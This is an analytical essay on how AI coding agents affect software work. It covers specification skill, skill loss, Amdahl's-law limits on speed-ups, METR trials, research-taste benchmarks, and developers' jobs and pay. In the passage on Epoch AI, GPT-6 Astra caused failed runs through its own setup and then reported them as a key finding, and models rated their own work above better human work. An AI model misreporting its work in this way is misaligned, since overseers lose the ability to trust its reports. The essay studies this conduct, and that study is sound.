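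Agents have since taken over much of that loop, because they run the program and read the errors themselves. In Anthropic's data, the share of sessions that people spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% in seven months. A non-programmer who would have got stuck in 2025 may not get stuck now, so findings about non-programmers go out of date quickly. Some of those findings never applied to them. *Vibe coding* (2025) calls programming expertise essential, but acknowledges that it observed only experienced programmers.

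*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes an educator with no background in software who wrote a specification for an application to manage school trips and had Google's tool build it. The tool made significant mistakes, but she tested the application and got the bugs corrected. She had already taken an online course and made more than 20 other things with Google's AI. Her case shows that someone can specify and build a small, useful program without having learned to code. One case can't show how often such attempts succeed, and her own testing might miss problems such as a leak of children's details.

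### Does specifying depend on having written code?

People wrote exact specifications long before there were computers. Those who draft tax rules or knitting patterns have to cover every case, and most have never programmed. Thorgeirsson and colleagues review an earlier experiment in which people explained, to a model and to another person, how to turn certain inputs into outputs. Those with programming experience did only modestly better, and how people explained the task, such as whether they gave plenty of examples, mattered more.

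Writing code could still be a good way to learn to specify, because a computer exposes every gap in the instructions. An agent gives some of this feedback, since a vague request produces a wrong program within minutes and the user can see what was missing. But it hides other gaps by filling them with sensible guesses. Practice with models did not obviously help the students in Zurich. Those who used them most often did somewhat worse, though weaker students may rely on them more.

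The clearest evidence on what people learn when AI writes the code is a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They recruited 52 programmers who had used Python for more than a year but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run, and to retrieve records and handle missing ones. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could see their code and write the whole answer if asked.

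Afterwards everyone took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on the ideas behind Trio, reading code and finding bugs. In two trial runs on another recruitment platform, between a quarter and a third of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, so Shen and Tamkin changed platforms and relied on screen recordings.

According to Anthropic's summary of the experiment, the programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%. The group with AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on the debugging questions. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned.

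The way people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal:

| What they did with the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
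| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find or check for errors again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

Five people who let the assistant write code but also asked it for explanations scored at least as well as the average programmer without AI. This suggests that lower scores come from not thinking about the code, and that typing it isn't essential. But the groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so these five may have scored well because they were more curious.

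Other experiments differ on how long the loss lasts. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students with AI scored 89% on a coding assessment, against 69% for those without, but did worse on a quiz about the material both immediately and later. Right after the session, 48% of the AI users could accurately recall a line of the code they had submitted, compared with 85% of the other students. *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023) found no such harm. Beginners who had used a code generator did as well without it as those who hadn't used one, and slightly better a week later, though that advantage wasn't statistically significant. They had also modified code by hand during the training, which may be why they kept up.

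None of these experiments tested how well people specify problems. An agent can supply technical details like how Trio works, and somebody who forgets them can still say precisely what a program should do. The loss matters more for checking an agent's work, since debugging suffered most. It may also matter for later changes, if Naur was right that the understanding they need comes from building the program. Both problems would affect future supervisors of agents who never got the practice, and there will be more of them if companies hire fewer beginners.

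### How far the three skills come apart

Programming knowledge and clear expression are separate skills, and each seems to help. The Zurich experiment is fairly convincing evidence of this, at least for students building small applications with a 2025 model. The evidence also suggests that knowing which cases a program must handle and what information it needs is more useful than knowing a programming language. Someone could plausibly learn this without becoming a programmer, but nobody seems to have tested that directly.

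Domain knowledge is probably the most important of the three skills for deciding what a program should do, but it is also the one researchers have measured worst. The classroom experiments gave everyone the goal in advance, and Anthropic's rating combines domain knowledge with the other two skills. Anthropic found that people in other occupations do nearly as well as software workers, which is the best evidence that domain experts can manage without a programming career. But nobody tested whether those people knew how to program, so the finding doesn't show that domain experts can manage without programming knowledge.

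An experiment could settle much of this by giving the same accounting task and the same agent to accountants who can't program, programmers who know no accounting, and people who know both. Hidden tests would include awkward month-end cases, and independent graders would rate how clearly each person wrote. Six months later, the same people would adapt their programs to a new tax rule. If the accountants did as well as the people with both skills on the first task, programming knowledge would add little to specifying the problem. If they then fell behind on the second, programming knowledge would help mostly in keeping a program sound as it changes, which a study of single sessions can't measure.

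## How much faster does software work get if only the coding is automated?

A developer who hands the coding to an agent still has to find out what users want, review changes and go to meetings, so the time saved depends on how much of the job was coding. Developers who say that writing code was never the hard part often add that it never took most of their time, and conclude that agents can't speed up their work by much. Their arithmetic is correct only if the rest of the work stays the same.

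### How much of the job is coding?

One of the lowest estimates of the time developers spend coding comes from Microsoft. For *Time Warp*, Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked 484 of the company's developers in mid-2024 how many hours they had spent on each of 16 activities over the previous five working days. Coding took about 11% of the time, slightly less than meetings and other communication (12%). Debugging took 9%, designing new systems 6% and reviewing code 5%. The developers wanted to spend about 20% of their time coding. Only 8% of those invited completed the survey, and a company security drive at the time may have made those weeks unusual.

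*Today was a Good Day*, an earlier Microsoft study by Meyer, Barr and colleagues, draws on 5,971 responses in which developers described their working day. *Satisfaction and Performance of Software Developers during Enforced Work from Home* (2021) reports that those developers spent 17% of a typical day coding and 14% fixing bugs, and puts coding at 18% to 20% in its own survey. Thomas Zimmermann, who worked on both studies, said on a Microsoft Research podcast in 2019 that Microsoft developers wrote code for 96 minutes on a good day and 66 on a bad one.

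Those figures rely on people's memories. The *Global Code Time Report* uses software that records coding as it happens, and gives a median of 55 minutes of coding on Wednesdays, the busiest day, and 46 on Fridays. Fifty-five minutes is about 11% of an eight-hour day.

The high figures come from studies that count more activities as coding. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) compares surveys by IDC and Atlassian, which put coding at 16%, with one that put it above 60% by including related work such as debugging and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). Kumar and colleagues listed debugging, refactoring and writing tests separately, so their 11% covers little more than writing new features. Whether reading counts as coding also makes a big difference. *Profiling Software Developers with Process Mining and N-Gram Language Models* (2021) cites a field study in which professionals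 spent 58% of their time understanding programs, often in web browsers and documents. If a developer reads code for 40 minutes and then types for five, one study might record 45 minutes of coding and another five.

Older studies also disagree about how developers spend their time at work. Meyer, Fritz and colleagues (2018) cite one in which developers spent most of their time coding and another in which they spent most of it reading documentation.

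The effect of a tool depends on the share of time developers spend on the tasks it speeds up. That share is probably between 11% and 20% for a tool that only completes lines as a developer types. A coding agent also reads code, runs tests and looks for bugs, so the share could be 60% or more.

### The limit

Suppose a job takes one unit of time, and coding takes a share s of it. If coding becomes k times faster and nothing else changes, coding now takes s/k and the rest still takes 1 − s. The whole job therefore speeds up by

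1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

As k grows, s/k shrinks towards zero, so the speed-up can never exceed 1/(1 − s). Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a whole program runs when one part runs faster.

| Share of time that speeds up (s) | Speed-up if that part becomes 10 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 11% (writing new features, by the Microsoft survey) | 1.11 | 1.12 |
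| 25% | 1.29 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 1.82 | 2 |
| 60% (coding in the broad sense) | 2.17 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.26 | 10 |

Most of the gain comes from the first tenfold speedup in coding. If a company's developers spend a quarter of their time coding, making that part twice as fast makes the whole job 1.14 times as fast. Making it ten times as fast raises the overall speedup to 1.29, and a hundred times as fast raises it to only 1.33. The company would therefore gain very little from replacing a fast model with a much faster one.

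People who apply this law sometimes confuse doubling the speed of coding with removing it. On a personal blog, Dubach (2026) puts coding at 25% to 35% of the software lifecycle and concludes that even a "100% coding speedup" improves the whole by at most 15% to 25%. That is roughly right if coding becomes twice as fast, but if coding took no time, the gain would be 33% to 54%.

The last row of the table shows Brooks's condition for a tenfold gain: accidental work must take up more than nine-tenths of the total. He estimated that it takes up half or less, which would limit the speedup to a factor of two.

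In an earlier book, Brooks advised managers to allow only a sixth of a software task for coding. Bennett, in *Let's talk about LLMs*, uses this to argue that faster coding can't help much, and if coding is a sixth of the work, even instant coding would make the whole task only 1.2 times as fast. But coding is not the same as accidental work. Waiting for a slow test run is accidental but isn't coding, while a developer who notices halfway through the email code that some borrowers have no address is doing essential work while coding. Time-use surveys therefore can't show how much of the work is accidental. And falling short of a tenfold speedup is a weak objection to a technology that might double what developers get done, which would be a very large gain by the standards of most industries.

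### Doing different work

The formula applies to somebody who does the same work as before in less time. In *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (2026), Cunningham, of METR, shows that it gives the lower bound on the productivity gain. It is exact when coding and other work are perfect complements, meaning that each is useless without a fixed amount of the other, like left and right shoes. At the other extreme, if they are perfect substitutes, a developer could do only the faster kind of work and become k times as productive.

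Suppose AI makes a developer five times as fast at a task that took 10% of their time. If the mix of work stays fixed, Amdahl's law gives an 8.7% rise in output, and no speedup on that task could raise output by more than 11%. Output can rise further if the mix changes. If the developer still spends 10% of their time on the task, and so does more of it, output rises by 17.5%. If the task and the rest of the work can replace each other fairly easily, output rises by 40%.

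A single feature needs a nearly fixed mix of coding and working out what the code should do. The library can't use its reminder program until somebody has settled the rules with the librarians, and writing more code won't replace that conversation. Over a month, developers can change the mix by taking on jobs that need a lot of code and little discussion, such as cleaning up an old program.

An example from METR (2026) shows how much this changes the measurement. An engineer works eight hours a day and produces four documents and four code changes, each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a code change. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, and now produces four documents and eight code changes.

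- The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%. This is the formula's answer for s = 0.5 and k = 2.
- The new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI and now takes eight, a gain of 50%.
- The gain in value lies between the two. If value is the square root of documents times code changes, it is 41%.

The three figures differ much more when the speed-up is large. If a code change used to take five hours and now takes one, they are 67%, 200% and 124%. Asking people how long their current work would have taken without AI gives the highest figure, because it includes work they would never have done by hand. METR calls such work "Cadillac tasks", after the idea that AI has made a Cadillac as cheap as a Toyota. Cunningham imagines spending five minutes a day on literature reviews that would take eight hours without ChatGPT. Counting the reviews as eight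 hours gives him about sixteen hours of work in an eight-hour day, but his real gain is much smaller than a doubling because he wouldn't have spent eight hours on them by hand.

The coding share used in the formula must also be the share from before AI arrived. Suppose a developer now spends 10% of the week coding, at five times the old speed, and the mix of work hasn't changed. Coding must then have taken about 36% of the week before, and the overall gain is 40%. Using today's 10% in the formula would give only 8.7%. If a new survey shows that developers hardly code any more, that could therefore be because agents have already saved them a great deal of time.

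### More to review and more to repair

The other work can also grow. In the Microsoft survey, coding took 11% of the time, and debugging and code review together took 14%. If r is the share of debugging and review, and the time they take is multiplied by g, the speed-up becomes

1 / ((1 − s − r) + s/k + g × r).

If coding takes 11% of working time (s = 0.11) and becomes 10 times faster (k = 10), and debugging and review take 14% (r = 0.14), the work as a whole gets 11% faster when the time spent on debugging and review stays the same (g = 1). It gets 3% faster if that time grows by half, and the gain disappears if it grows by 71%.

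Bennett quotes an example from the head of Tailscale, a networking company. Claude writes a change in 3 minutes that would have taken a person 30, but a colleague still takes five hours to review it. The whole process drops from 330 minutes to 303, which makes it 9% faster. Much of the five hours is presumably waiting, and the developer can start something else in the meantime. But that produces another change for the same reviewer, so the queue gets longer unless reviewing speeds up too.

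Two industry reports that Bennett summarises suggest that checking and repair work has grown. DORA, a research programme on software delivery, found that teams that adopted AI delivered more but also had more releases that needed urgent repair. CircleCI, which sells tools for testing and releasing software, wrote in 2026 that most of the teams it studied saw little or no increase in throughput. Success rates for changes to the main version of a program had fallen to 70.8%, the lowest in over five years, and teams took 13% longer to recover from a failure. By CircleCI's calculation, a team that makes five such changes a day and falls from 90% success to 70% has three breakages every two days instead of one. These are comparisons over time or between teams, so other changes in the industry may explain part of the difference. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure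 Rates* (2026) describes a similar finding, that the bottleneck has moved to debugging, understanding code and maintenance, but a company that sells debugging tools paid for the survey.

An agent that needs help half as often won't necessarily halve the time people spend helping it. METR (2026) points out that it will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure will take a person longer to fix.

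Agents can also do some of the checking. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer now reads proposed changes before they go into the codebase. Anthropic ran it on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website. Anthropic still expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it.

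### What trials have found

The best-known trial found that AI slowed developers down. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reports that in early 2025 METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and gave them 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task, which mostly meant the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

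By the formula, faster coding can never slow the whole job down, so other work, such as writing prompts or correcting the results, must have added more time than AI saved these developers. They also knew their projects well, so a model had less to add. The models they used are now almost two years old, which makes the trial weak evidence about today's agents, but its finding that developers misjudge their own speed is still relevant.

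METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents. METR (2026) reported data from 57 developers on more than 800 tasks. The ten who had taken part in the first trial finished tasks in 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new recruits in 4% less. Both confidence intervals included no effect (from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new recruits).

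METR thinks these figures are probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others refused to take part, though probably in part because pay had been cut from $150 to $50 an hour. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, so nobody knew exactly how long a task had taken. METR concluded that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much faster.

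Trials like these measure time on single coding tasks, without the meetings and planning that fill much of a developer's week. They also can't show whether a team delivers more. A randomised comparison of whole teams over several months would be better evidence, but it will be hard to run if developers won't work without AI. One developer in the METR trial compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking taxis.

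### Eight times the code

Company data show far larger gains in the amount of code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If coding and other work had to stay in fixed proportions and AI sped up only the coding, an engineer who used to spend half the day coding could at most double their output, including their output of code. So either the mix of work has changed, or AI has also sped up much of the other work, or the extra code is worth less per line. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

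METR researcher Kwa (2026) estimated the gain in total output by assuming that Anthropic's researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. If they still divide their time the same way, total output rises by a factor of M^s, where M is the factor by which code output grew and s is the share of time spent coding. With M = 8 and s = 0.5, this is √8, or about 2.8. Different assumptions about how easily coding can replace other work hardly change the estimate, because the eightfold increase in code rules out the extreme cases. He then allowed for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code, which lowered the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7.

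AI also tends to write longer code for the same job. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.8 times as long as it needs to be, Kwa's estimate falls to about 2. His best guess is 2.5, but he notes that others at METR disagree. The result also depends heavily on the coding share, s. The formula gives 1.7 with s = 0.25 instead of 0.5, and 1.3 with the 11% from Microsoft.

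Surveys also give lower figures when they ask about value. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median respondent estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much on projects they would have done anyway, though the company suspects the real figure was lower. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, mostly from outside the AI companies, between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR checked the public work of two people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value and concluded that both had overstated it. METR's own staff, who know how badly developers misjudged themselves in 2025, reported the smallest gains of any group.

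METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at results instead. Lorica (2026) summarises its findings in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Over 11 weeks, a small METR team studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Improving models takes computing power as well as people's work, so unless computing power also grew faster, researchers' output would have to more than double for the pace of improvement to double.

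Gains in code output therefore clearly exceed gains in the results the code is meant to produce, as they also did in Chen and Stratton's 718 firms and in Google's AI research. The lowest ceilings in the table also don't fit Anthropic's results well. A doubling would be impossible if AI sped up only the 11% of time that Microsoft's developers spent writing new features, so agents at Anthropic must be speeding up much more than typing.

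Some of the extra code is still useful. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors to a thousandth of its earlier rate. The engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years, so nobody would have done it by hand. That makes it a Cadillac task by METR's definition, but the company's customers may well have noticed the improvement.

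## Can models decide what is worth building?

When code takes little effort to write, a team can build far more than it has reason to, so choosing what to build matters more. An agent could write the library's reminder program in an afternoon. But the library might lose fewer books by lending them for an extra week, or be better off buying a program that a hundred other libraries already use. An agent that asks good questions about reminders can learn what the program should do without learning whether the library needs it.

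Some people who think developers' jobs are safe now base their case more on the choice of what is worth building than on writing specifications. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) give the fullest version of this argument in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*.

### Deciding, executing and delivering

Narayanan and Kapoor divide software work into three layers. Deciding covers framing the problem, specifying and planning. Executing covers design and implementation. Delivering covers testing, integration, maintenance and taking responsibility for what the team ships. A developer may move between the layers many times a day, and all three require a deep understanding of the code, the business and its surroundings. They call this a sandwich and think AI has compressed only the middle layer, executing. Because they include design in that layer, they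 credit AI with more than developers who count decomposition as part of the hard work do.

Their main evidence is a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. With agents, the developers wrote eight times as many lines of code but published only 30% more releases. By the rule that Kwa applied to Anthropic, these figures imply that coding was about 13% of the job, since 8^0.13 is about 1.3. That is close to the 11% that Microsoft's developers reported. Releases are a crude measure of output, though, since one may contain a single fix and another a year's work.

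A smaller part of the same study, on mobile apps, is more relevant to what is worth building. Narayanan and Kapoor mention in a note that people didn't use the resulting apps any more than before. They attribute this to consumer apps competing for a roughly fixed amount of attention, and they expect business software to have more room to grow.

These figures suggest where work gets stuck when people make the decisions, but they can't show whether it would still get stuck if models made them. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would, because deciding means weighing users' needs, market signals, an organisation's priorities and sometimes regulation. They expect people to hand over more decisions as models improve. But once every company can leave a decision to a model, making it well no longer gives any of them an advantage, so the value of human decisions shifts to harder questions. If any library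 can have a model word its reminders, librarians can spend their time on whether to share a catalogue with the next town. Narayanan and Kapoor see no limit to this process because software keeps getting more complex.

They argue that today's models are too unreliable for a team to deliver critical code that nobody has fully tested and understood. Even if models became reliable, societies could choose to keep people accountable through norms, law and policy. Liability law and industry rules already do much of this. Engineers would then be like crane operators, who control the machine while it does the lifting.

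Critics reply that companies won't pay people to supervise agents. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that stories of unsupervised agents deleting a company's database spread because such carelessness is unusual, and that other teams learn from them to be careful. They admit that nobody has good data on how often people let agents do risky work unsupervised.

They also say that the outer layers have resisted AI for reasons other than the models' limits, but some of their reasons concern those limits, since weighing users' needs against an organisation's priorities and being reliable are both abilities. The point about competition explains why any decisions left to people would be valuable, but it doesn't establish that any will be left. If a model could answer the harder questions as well as people can, companies would hand those over too, and their advantage would have to come from something else,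 such as their customers' data. Accountability doesn't depend on how good models become, but companies and legislators decide whether to require it.

### People who expect models to do the whole job

Latent Space, a publication for engineers who build with AI, had early access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and tried it on every practical task its writers could think of. In September they called it one of a new class of models that are "fully capable AI Engineers". They also reported that Greg Brockman of OpenAI said artificial general intelligence had arrived, and that his colleague Jakub Pachocki called the model the automated research intern he had wanted. But interns usually work on problems that somebody else has picked, and the Latent Space writers had picked the tasks they gave the model.

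Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, comes close to the same verdict on a Claude model in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026). He judges it "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do on a computer. His definition leaves out dealing with other people, and he notes that most jobs involve more than a computer. In one test, he let Fable choose the project by asking for the most impressive thing he could show his readers at its launch. It chose to make a video with a twist at the end, which he thought was as good as an expert's. This is a small case of deciding what to build, though Mollick set the purpose and judged the result.

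At Google DeepMind, agents already make some decisions about what to work on. The lab's Koray Kavukcuoglu said that they control part of its computing budget, though the lab hasn't said how much, and choose experiments to run for the next Gemini model (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*). He also attributes much of the lab's recent progress to AI helping to build its successors (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). But he expects people to keep overseeing the work, and thinks fully self-improving AI is still far off.

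Researchers call good judgement about what to work on "taste". In *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, a post on a personal blog, the blogger says they used to think that taste came from long immersion in a community and was hard to write down, which is close to Naur's view of the theory of a program. Anthropic's account of its own AI use persuaded the blogger that models would acquire taste anyway.

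### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures part of this judgement with eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing the data on which to train a model. The model under test describes an experiment in words, a separate coding agent writes the code, runs it and reports the result, and the model decides what to try next. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one powerful chip.

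They also recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts were paid to read about their subject for 4 to 16 hours, then used the same coding agent under the same limits, with no AI help in designing experiments. At least two experts attempted each problem, and Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best attempt.

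The multiplier is the time the expert needed to reach a result divided by the time the model needed to reach the same result. If the expert's final result took all 40 hours and a model matched it after 20, the model's multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model's final result after 40 hours matched what the expert had reached after 10, its multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25.

Claude Opus 5.5 averaged a multiplier of 2.3 (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results, regardless of time taken, has doubled only about every 15 months. Models' speed at matching an expert's result has therefore improved much faster than their ability to surpass it.

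The experts were still better at judging whether a result was meaningful. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run, while the strongest experts measured early on how much the score varied between repeated runs and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas in 540 solutions that models had submitted, and found no component that wasn't already in published work. The same was true of the experts, who mostly combined published methods. The lack of invention therefore doesn't distinguish models from people, at least over 40 hours of experiments.

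Developers rarely have a reliable score for their work. To imitate this, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems and told the models only that a score existed. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. These drops could be due to chance, since there were only four problems. The experts always had the score, and they might also have done worse without it.

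Deciding what software to build is more like the version without a score, and it also involves choosing the problem, which Jaffe and Sherburn did themselves in TasteVal. *TastyBench*, another project on measuring research taste, calls this choice strategic taste, or "picking what mountain to climb on", and calls the design of experiments tactical taste. TasteVal measures only tactical taste. It suggests that an agent could do well at finding the wording and sending time that bring back the most books, once the librarians had decided that returned books were the goal. It is little evidence that an agent could decide whether to send reminders at all. Scoring in TasteVal also typically takes under ten minutes, while the library would wait weeks to see what each change did.

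The trend may matter more than the current level. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the trend into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI progress, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation and warn that it is too optimistic if models improve more slowly at picking problems than at experiments.

### Work without a score

Anthropic's TASTE benchmark tests the choice of problem more directly. It contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and scores models on how often they prefer the same proposal as experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 did best, agreeing with the researchers 60% of the time at its highest effort setting, when guessing would give 50%. Anthropic estimates that other human researchers would agree 77% of the time. Before discussing the proposals, though, the researchers agreed with their peers barely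 more often than chance.

Agents have also done poorly at finding new methods on their own. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which agents tried to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In that technique, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and their best efforts achieved 15% of the paper's gains.

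Epoch AI has also tried to automate its own work, which ranges from designing graphics to planning research projects. In an October round described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), it gave six models 11 tasks and graded the results against the standards it applies to its employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65%.

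Newer models still fell short in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre.

Many of the failures came from poor judgement. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models, though its own setup had caused them. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphics to learn from but still crammed too much into a chart, while the human designer drew a simple one. In November the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts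 and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which makes them poor judges of whether they have succeeded.

Models can choose experiments more efficiently than experts in TasteVal, yet at Epoch AI a model mistook a setup error for a discovery. The difference is most likely due to scoring. In TasteVal a bad idea soon led to a low score, but at Epoch AI only the model's own judgement could have revealed the mistake.

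Epoch AI's test is therefore a better guide than TasteVal to whether models can decide what to build, because a product manager also has to tell an important result from an accident without a score. It still isn't a close match, because people at Epoch AI had already chosen the tasks, and good taste in research reports isn't the same as good taste in software. The average also doesn't show how much work remains, since output that meets 82% of the standard might need ten minutes of correction or a fresh start. Models are improving quickly, though. If the two rounds are comparable, the best average rose from 65% to 82% in under a month. Epoch AI had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work.

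### How often people still step in

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the automation of AI research, including how much the company's own staff contribute. According to Decrypt's October article on the assessment, "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet", AI wrote most of the production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

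This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that models write the code and people direct them. But the figure counts changes, so one made from a one-sentence instruction may count the same as one that took an afternoon of joint work. It also describes what people did, which isn't always what they had to do. An engineer might steer an agent because the agent lacked a fact or made a bad choice, or because the company wants a person involved. A better model would make fewer bad choices, but it wouldn't change the company's policy.

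Models can't yet do all the work in the middle layer either. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models. OpenAI says people are still central to AI development. Some of the steering at DeepMind may likewise be help with hard code rather than decisions about what to build.

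### Information, judgement and authority

Some of the information a model lacks is known only to people. For example, only two officials may know of the city's plan to merge its library with a neighbouring town's. Better models can get more of this information by asking better questions and reading more of what an organisation writes down. The rest depends on access. A company may not let an agent read its contracts or listen to its board meetings, and the two officials may not want to tell anyone yet. Human developers face the same barrier until their colleagues trust them. An organisation could give an agent the same access at any time, so people have this advantage only as long as organisations choose not to.

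Other information doesn't exist until somebody tries something. Nobody knows how borrowers will react to text messages before the library sends some. An agent could run that trial as well as a person could, if the library allowed it.

Judging what matters partly means predicting, for example, whether borrowers will read the reminders or whether the program will still be useful after the merger. Better models could learn to make such predictions well, because they can be trained on whether past ones turned out right. The evidence from TasteVal and Epoch AI gives no sign of a fixed limit. Progress will probably be slower than on TasteVal, because the results take months to arrive and other things change in the meantime. People have to learn under the same conditions, and the extra apps that didn't lead to any extra use suggest that they often predict badly.

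Prediction alone can't settle whether fewer lost books are worth more annoyed borrowers, because that depends on what the city wants its library to be. The city council gets to decide this because it represents the people who pay for the library, even if a model would decide more wisely. A model might forecast the council's choices very accurately, and the council might then let it settle small questions. Letting it settle large ones would be a political decision, which the council would still have to make however capable the model was.

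Authority includes the power to commit an organisation to a course of action and the duty to answer for the result. DeepMind's agents show that an organisation can delegate that power, at least up to a limit, and better models will make organisations more willing to do so. The duty is harder to delegate. If the reminder program emails children against the city's rules, the city can discipline a manager or sue a supplier, but punishing a model would compensate nobody. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest here, because laws and contracts settle who pays, and better models don't change them.

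The need for someone to be accountable protects a human role, though not necessarily a developer's. Lifts once had operators. Now they carry people unattended, and an owner, a manufacturer and an inspector answer for them, though most owners couldn't repair one. A library that buys its reminder program already relies on a supplier in the same way, and no one on its staff has to understand the code.

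The number of people needed to take responsibility for software depends on how much each of them has to check. An engineer who reads every change can take responsibility for only as much code as she can read. If agents became reliable enough that she, her employer and its insurers accepted tests and spot checks instead, she could take responsibility for many times more. Better models can't take over that responsibility, but they can greatly reduce the work it requires.

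## What happens to developers' jobs and pay?

An engineer who can take responsibility for many times more software is worth more to her employer, but the employer may then need fewer engineers. A developer's pay depends on how many other people could do the work that agents leave to people and how much of that work customers want, and the share of tasks that agents take over determines neither. People who say that coding was never the hard part therefore can't conclude, as they usually do, that developers will keep most of their value because agents are taking over only the smaller part of the job.

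The US Bureau of Labor Statistics now ranks occupations by their exposure to AI, and web developers are among the 206 in the top group. According to TechInformed, the ranking reflects how many of a job's tasks AI can help with or complete and doesn't predict which jobs will disappear.

### Accounting clerks and inventory clerks

*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares accounting clerks, who recorded transactions and reconciled bank statements, with inventory clerks, who checked stock, kept records and worked out prices. Software took over much of both jobs during the same decades. Between 1980 and 2018, accounting clerks' average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17, while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Inventory clerks' pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43, while their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million.

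Autor and Thompson argue that this happened because software removed different kinds of task in the two jobs. It took over accounting clerks' basic bookkeeping and left them the problems that took training to solve, while inventory clerks lost their calculations and were left with counting and stocking, which almost anyone can do.

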